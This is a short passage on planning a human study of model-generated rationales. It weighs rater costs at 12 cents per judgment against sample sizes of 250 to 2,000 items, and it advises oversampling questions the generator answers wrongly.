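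Cost is not a strong reason to stop at 250. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid 12 cents for each head-to-head judgment. At that rate, three raters for each of 2,000 items would cost $720, plus the platform's fees. Adding a second group of raters who see the correct answer would double the price, and raters who don't see it may take longer.

Testing rationales for wrong answers probably takes fewer items because their effects should be larger. If they changed 30% of the answers and lowered accuracy by 10 points, about 230 items would be enough. But a generator that is right 90% of the time would produce only 200 such rationales in a random sample of 2,000 questions, so researchers should oversample the questions it gets wrong.
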